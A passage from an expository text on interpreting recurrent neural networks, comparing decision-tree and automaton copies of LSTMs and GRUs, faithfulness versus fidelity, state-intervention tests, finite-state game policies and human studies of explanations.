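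Even a small tree of this kind is hard to read because each split can use a weighted sum of all the inputs. Monke and colleagues consider the trees too complex to understand directly and use them to calculate how much each input contributes.

RENTT can't convert an LSTM exactly. It would have to approximate the curved sigmoid and tanh functions with straight segments, and more segments make the tree exponentially larger. An LSTM also multiplies its gates by other values that depend on the input, and these products aren't linear even if the gates are. Monke and colleagues work out the theory for plain RNNs, but their program handles only fully connected networks. For an RNN, the depth of the tree is multiplied by the number of time steps, so 64 units and ten hourly time steps would give 640 levels.

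Because unused branches are left out, the tree is exact only for the data used to build it and for new inputs that produce a pattern already in the tree. If a new input produces a different pattern, the tree has no branch for it, and someone has to add one from the original network. The missing branch is at least visible, whereas an extracted DFA gives an answer for every string, including those on which it differs from the LSTM.

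## Does a copy that behaves like the LSTM show the LSTM's reasons?

Even if a copy is proven to always give the same answers as the LSTM, it may compute them differently. Suppose that in one hospital, every patient on a ventilator receives a sedative and no other patient does. The LSTM rates patients as high-risk if they are on a ventilator. A decision tree trained to copy it could split on either input, since both separate the patients perfectly. If it splits on the sedative, it will agree with the LSTM on every patient in the hospital, but a doctor who reads the tree would wrongly conclude that the LSTM bases its ratings on the sedative.

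The mistake shows only when a record contains one of the two inputs without the other. If a new ward has 100 patients and 20 of them are on ventilators without a sedative, the LSTM rates those 20 as high-risk and the tree doesn't, so agreement falls to 80%. Researchers can also test for the mistake without such a ward, by deleting the sedative from a ventilated patient's record and running both models again. Only the tree's prediction changes. Real cases may be less clear, because the training data contained no such patient, and the LSTM's response to an unusual record may have little to do with how it handles ordinary ones.

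Two models can also use the same inputs but take different steps. To tell whether a string has an even number of 1s, one network might switch a value back and forth at every 1, while another counts the 1s and checks the total at the end. Both are right about every string as long as the count stays exact. A two-state DFA gives the same outputs as both networks but describes only the first one's steps, and comparing outputs can't show that it fails to describe the second's.

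### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. The tree in the ventilator example is plausible, because sedated patients in intensive care are often very ill, but it isn't faithful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's belief has legal consequences.

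They reject two common ways of testing faithfulness. Asking people to rate explanations measures only plausibility, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness wouldn't need an explanation. Comparing explanations with human-provided correct answers doesn't work either, because an explanation also has to account for the model's mistakes. They apply the same standard to the readable models that Rudin recommends, because they think the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified.

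Low fidelity shows that a copy is unfaithful, for the reason Rudin gives. Researchers can conclude that a copy with the same answers is faithful only if they assume that models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind many published tests and leave whether it is valid to later work. The two ways of checking for an even number of 1s are a counterexample, because they give the same answers but reason differently.

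A simpler model has to leave something out, so expecting perfect faithfulness may also be unrealistic. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to measure degrees of faithfulness. An explanation might be faithful enough for some tasks or kinds of input but not others. They leave developing such a measure as a challenge for the field.

### Students refitted on new samples

A tree that changes whenever someone refits it is a doubtful guide to its teacher. Decision trees are prone to this because a small difference in the data can change an early split, and all later splits depend on it. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) point out in *Approximation Trees* that this instability matters less if the tree replaces the teacher, since the tree then makes the predictions. If the tree is supposed to explain the teacher, its structure shouldn't depend on which sample the researchers drew.

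The teacher can help, because it can label as many made-up cases as researchers want. Before each split, Zhou and colleagues estimate the probability $p$ that a new sample would favour a different split. If $p$ is above a chosen limit $\alpha$, they increase the number of cases from $n$ to roughly

$$n'=n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z_p}\right)^2$$

Here $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $q$. If 1,000 cases give $p=0.4$ and the limit $\alpha$ is 0.1, then $z_p$ is 0.25 and $z_\alpha$ is 1.28, so the program needs about 25,600 cases to choose this one split reliably.

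In a simulation with five inputs, Zhou and colleagues fitted a five-level decision tree 100 times to the same teacher, a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The fitted trees varied in structure when each split could use at most 10,000 or 100,000 cases, but all 100 had the same structure when the limit was a million. Fidelity, the trees' agreement with the forest, averaged about 95% and hardly depended on the limit. Trees with different structures therefore copied the forest about equally well, so fidelity could not have shown which of them to believe.

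They also used records of 836 people who had answered an 88-item depression questionnaire. With up to 500,000 made-up cases per split, 86 of 100 runs produced the same tree, which reaches a prediction after at most five questions and agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. Che and colleagues reported no results from refitting their hospital trees, so another sample might have produced different lists of important variables.

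A stable tree can still be unfaithful. In the ventilator example, a program that always breaks ties alphabetically would choose the sedative every time, whether or not the LSTM relied on it. The made-up cases can help because Zhou and colleagues create them by randomly changing real ones. Some made-up patients would then have a ventilator and no sedative, and the LSTM's answers for them would favour the correct split. Making up cases is harder for an LSTM than for a questionnaire because each hour of a made-up record has to fit the hours before it.

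Zhou and colleagues kept the teacher fixed and didn't test whether a forest trained on new patients would lead to the same tree. A doctor doesn't need that test to learn how one particular LSTM works, but would need it to learn about the disease from the tree.

### Matching which inputs matter

Researchers can also check whether the student relies on the same parts of a sequence as the LSTM. Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami (2026), in *Learning to Reason*, make this part of the training. Their method, temporal saliency distillation, replaces a short stretch of a series with the same stretch from an example of another class. The importance of the stretch is the resulting change in the prediction:

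$$S(t,z)=KL\big(P(Y\mid X)\,\|\,P(Y\mid\tilde X(t,z))\big)$$

Here $X$ is the original series, $\tilde X$ is the altered one, $t$ is the step where the altered stretch begins and $z$ is its length. With two classes, a stretch scores 0.23 if altering it lowers the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.6, and 0.002 if altering it lowers the probability to 0.88. The researchers scored 50 five-step stretches in each 100-step series, using probabilities softened by a temperature of 8. They divided each model's scores by their average and penalised the student when its scaled scores differed from the teacher's. The students also learned from the true labels.

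In the main test, the teacher was a three-layer LSTM with 812,008 parameters and the student was an LSTM with eight units and 1,480 parameters. On all seven datasets in the fidelity test, the new students matched the teacher's predictions more often than students from ordinary distillation. Hewa Dehigahawattage and colleagues then used four standard methods to calculate importance maps for the students and the teacher. The new students' maps were closer to the teacher's in 27 of 28 comparisons.

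One of the four methods hides parts of the input, much as the training does, so the 39 to 74% drop in error on that measure isn't surprising. The other three use gradients, which the training didn't match directly, and the error still fell in 20 of 21 comparisons. This is fairly good evidence, from actual LSTMs, that the student came to rely on more of the time steps that the teacher relies on.

The two models could still use those steps differently. For example, one could respond to the average of five readings and the other to whether they are rising. The training score also ignores direction, since a stretch that raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 counts the same as one that lowers it from 0.5 to 0.2. The student is tiny, but it is still an LSTM, with the usual gates and hidden state. However, the score needs only a model's outputs, so researchers could also calculate it for a set of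 trees or a weighted automaton and report it alongside fidelity.

A study of image classifiers suggests that accuracy doesn't guarantee agreement on which inputs are important. In *Transferring Visual Explanations*, Czufarow and Babin (2026) distilled a large network into a smaller one with five combinations of temperature and soft-label weight, then made heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. In two of the five settings, the student's accuracy stayed within 0.1% of the same small network's accuracy without distillation, but its heatmap scores fell by 4.7 to 15.9%. With a soft-label weight of 0.9, accuracy fell by 2.3% and one of the coarse heatmap scores fell by 26.8%.

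Of the two measures of fine-grained attribution, only the share of the heatmap that lies on the object fell in every setting. The other, which is based on only the strongest pixels, rose in two settings, although the abstract states that fine-grained attribution fell in all of them.

Czufarow and Babin compared the students' heatmaps with outlines of the objects, not with the teacher's heatmaps. If the teacher recognised boats partly by the water around them, a student that did the same would get a low score. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the study measures plausibility, so it can't show how much of the teacher's reasoning the students lost.

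### Changing the LSTM's state

To check the steps of a calculation, researchers have to look inside the LSTM. Suppose the copy is a DFA with the transition function $\delta$. Let $s$ be the LSTM's hidden and cell states together, $f$ one step of the LSTM, and $\tau$ a rule that assigns a DFA state to every LSTM state. The rule fits if

$$\tau(f(s,x))=\delta(\tau(s),x)$$

for every symbol $x$ and every LSTM state that occurs. In other words, it makes no difference whether we run the LSTM for one step and then look up the DFA state, or look up the DFA state first and then follow its transition.

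A state vector can contain information that never affects the output, and a good enough classifier will still find it. Finding information in the LSTM's state therefore isn't enough to show that the LSTM uses it. A stronger test is to change the state and check whether the output changes as the copy predicts.

Take Tomita grammar 5, which accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Suppose someone claims that one part of the LSTM's state records whether the number of 0s is even and another part does the same for 1s. We can run the LSTM on two strings and move only the second part from one state to the other:

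| LSTM's state | Number of 0s | Number of 1s | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 001 | Even | Odd | Reject |
| After 011 | Odd | Even | Reject |
| After 001, with the "1s" part from 011 | Even | Even | Accept |

If the LSTM now accepts, that is good evidence for the claim, because it rejected both original strings. Moving the whole state would prove nothing, because the LSTM would behave as if it had read 011.

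A failed test is harder to interpret, because the LSTM may not keep the two facts in separate parts, or the combined state may be one it never reaches on its own. A DFA with four unlabelled states also doesn't show where in the LSTM to look. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) set a similar standard for models of the brain. They say a readable model should let scientists explain a result by how interventions would change it.

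Weiss, Wong, Wei and their colleagues tested their copies of LSTMs by comparing outputs or changing the inputs, but their tests did not involve the LSTM's internal state. Their results are therefore evidence about behaviour, and in Wei's case about which words matter, but not about the steps between input and output.

### Putting the simpler states back into the network

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, ran a related test on GRUs that play video games, taking the screen as input and choosing an action at every step. They trained a small network to compress each hidden state into a code whose every entry is −1, 0 or 1, and then to rebuild the hidden state from the code. They trained another to do the same for the features the GRU extracts from the screen. Then they inserted both networks into the GRU, so that all the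 information it carries between steps or takes from the screen passes through the codes.

If the codes leave out something the GRU needs, its performance drops. On Tomita grammar 5, the GRU was 100% accurate, but with codes of eight entries its accuracy fell to 95% and the final automaton had 115 states. With 16 entries, accuracy stayed at 100% and the automaton had the correct four states.

After insertion, Koul and colleagues fine-tuned the network where necessary to match the original GRU's action probabilities. They then listed the codes that occurred as the states of a Moore machine, a finite automaton in which every state has an action attached, and merged states that were equivalent. The ranges in the table cover four combinations of code sizes:

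| Game | GRU's score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94–98 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 25–85 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 365–520 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

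The scores right after insertion test the codes better, because fine-tuning changes the network. For Pong and Bowling, the codes kept nearly everything the GRU needed to play well. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board, and even the fine-tuned network didn't, so the codes lost something that is rarely needed but important.

A good score shows that the codes contain enough information to play, but not what any state means. It doesn't measure fidelity either.

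### What merging states can hide

The merged machines seemed easy to interpret. In the three-state machine for Pong, each observation led to the same next state from any current state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy reacted to the screen and needed no memory.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, later distrusted such machines because merging preserves the machine's actions regardless of what its states represent. Frames from very different moments of a game ended up in the same state. They therefore started from the unmerged machine and simplified only the drawing, for example by showing a long sequence of states without branches as a single arrow. This left the decision points, where the next state depends on the screen.

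For Pong, a machine with 384 states had just one important decision point, which the policy reached once per round. The policy had learned one routine for odd rounds and another for even rounds, when the ball starts in a very slightly different place. Danesh and colleagues calculated which pixels distinguished the frames that led to different branches. The ball and the tips of the paddles stood out, which looks like sensible play, although the frames were almost identical.

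They then removed branches one at a time, sending the machine down the most common branch instead, and kept each change if the score did not drop. For Pong, this left one fixed routine, which still scored 21. In all seven Atari games they tried, the pruned policy could likewise play without input from the screen and with no loss of score.

One analysis of Pong concluded that the policy needed no memory, and the other concluded that it needed no observations. Both can be right about what is needed, because these versions of the games had no randomness. The same actions always led to the same frames, so a policy could choose each move either from the current frame or from its place in a memorised sequence. As with the ventilator and the sedative, a test that replays the same game can't show which one the policy used.

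Pruning can also remove branches that a faithful account has to include. It shows that the odd-or-even branch was useless, but the original policy did take it.

In tasks with random starting positions, the machines were more informative. In CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole balanced, the pruned machine kept the full score of 500. It mostly moved between two states, one for pushing left and one for pushing right, and switched depending on the pole's speed and angle. In a harder task, landing a spacecraft, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points with one code size and 230 of 249 with another. Danesh and colleagues could explain some of these decisions but couldn't describe the whole machine concisely. On Atari games with added randomness, different runs of the same policy mostly passed through different states. The researchers couldn't tell whether their codes were too crude or the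 policy really consisted of many memorised routines.

### What people make of the explanations

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Thirty-two undergraduates first studied examples of a model's answers and predicted its answers to new cases. They then saw explanations and tried again. In another version of the test, they saw a case with the model's answer and had to predict its answer after a small change to the case. People can do well on such tests by guessing the correct answer, whether or not they understand the model, so Hase and Bansal balanced the number of cases the model got right and wrong.

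Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped. LIME, which fits a small linear model to the network's answers near one case, improved predictions on tables of personal data by 11.25 percentage points (margin of error 8.83). Explanations based on a similar known case improved predictions about changed cases by 9.53 points (margin of error 8.55). No method clearly helped with film reviews. Only two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so both results need repeating.

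The version of the test with changed cases is more relevant to faithfulness. If the change removes the sedative but not the ventilator, someone who has learned the wrong reason from the tree will mispredict the LSTM's output. Even a perfect result would show only that people can predict the model's behaviour, not that they know the steps behind it.

Hase and Bansal also asked the participants to rate the explanations. The ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped with changed cases. This is a reason to give little weight to the clinicians' approval of the 2015 hospital trees.

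An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2022), in *Model Distillation for Faithful Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to make a student both faithful and plausible. The task was to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to 47,724 hospital discharge summaries. For each code, they trained a linear model to match the teacher's probability. The linear model adds up one weight per word and ignores word order. None of the three teachers was an LSTM, but one was built from GRUs.

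They use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between outputs, which is fidelity. The students ranked the codes much like their teachers, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.84, but the students were worse at reproducing yes-or-no decisions. On one common measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the student of the GRU network scored 0.45, while a linear model trained directly on the true codes scored 0.51.

To explain a code, the method selects the four-word phrase with the highest average weight and shows it with five words on either side. Instead of having a doctor rate these passages, Wood-Doughty and colleagues trained a classifier to imitate one clinician's ratings from an earlier study. The classifier was right only 67.2% of the time. It counted 52 of 99 passages from the best student as informative, compared with 48 from that student's teacher and 35 from the linear model without a teacher. With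 the classifier's uncertainty included, the ranges for these counts overlap too much to distinguish the methods.

A student's explanation can be plausible without matching its teacher's. For one code, the student and teacher highlighted almost the same passage, about a mucus plug in the lung. But for a depression code, the teacher highlighted a passage about an overdose and a suicide attempt, while the student highlighted one about a psychiatrist's assessment. A doctor could accept either as a reason for the code. Even the teacher's passage may not show its real reason, because it comes from attention weights, and researchers disagree about whether those faithfully explain a model's predictions.

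Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the student and teacher agree on a particular prediction before using the student to explain the teacher. This check is easy and rules out the worst mismatches, but the ventilator tree would pass it for every patient in the original hospital.

The same freedom to choose among equally good copies makes deception possible. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed that explanations with high fidelity can mislead users about a model. Wood-Doughty and colleagues cite another study in which LIME and SHAP gave innocuous explanations for models that behaved in racist or sexist ways. Someone could also reverse the COMPAS mistake by publishing a tree that splits on postcode to hide an LSTM's reliance on race, if the two are closely linked in the data. A reader who has only the tree can't detect this, but someone with access to the LSTM can alter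 the recorded race, keep the postcode the same, and see whether the prediction changes.
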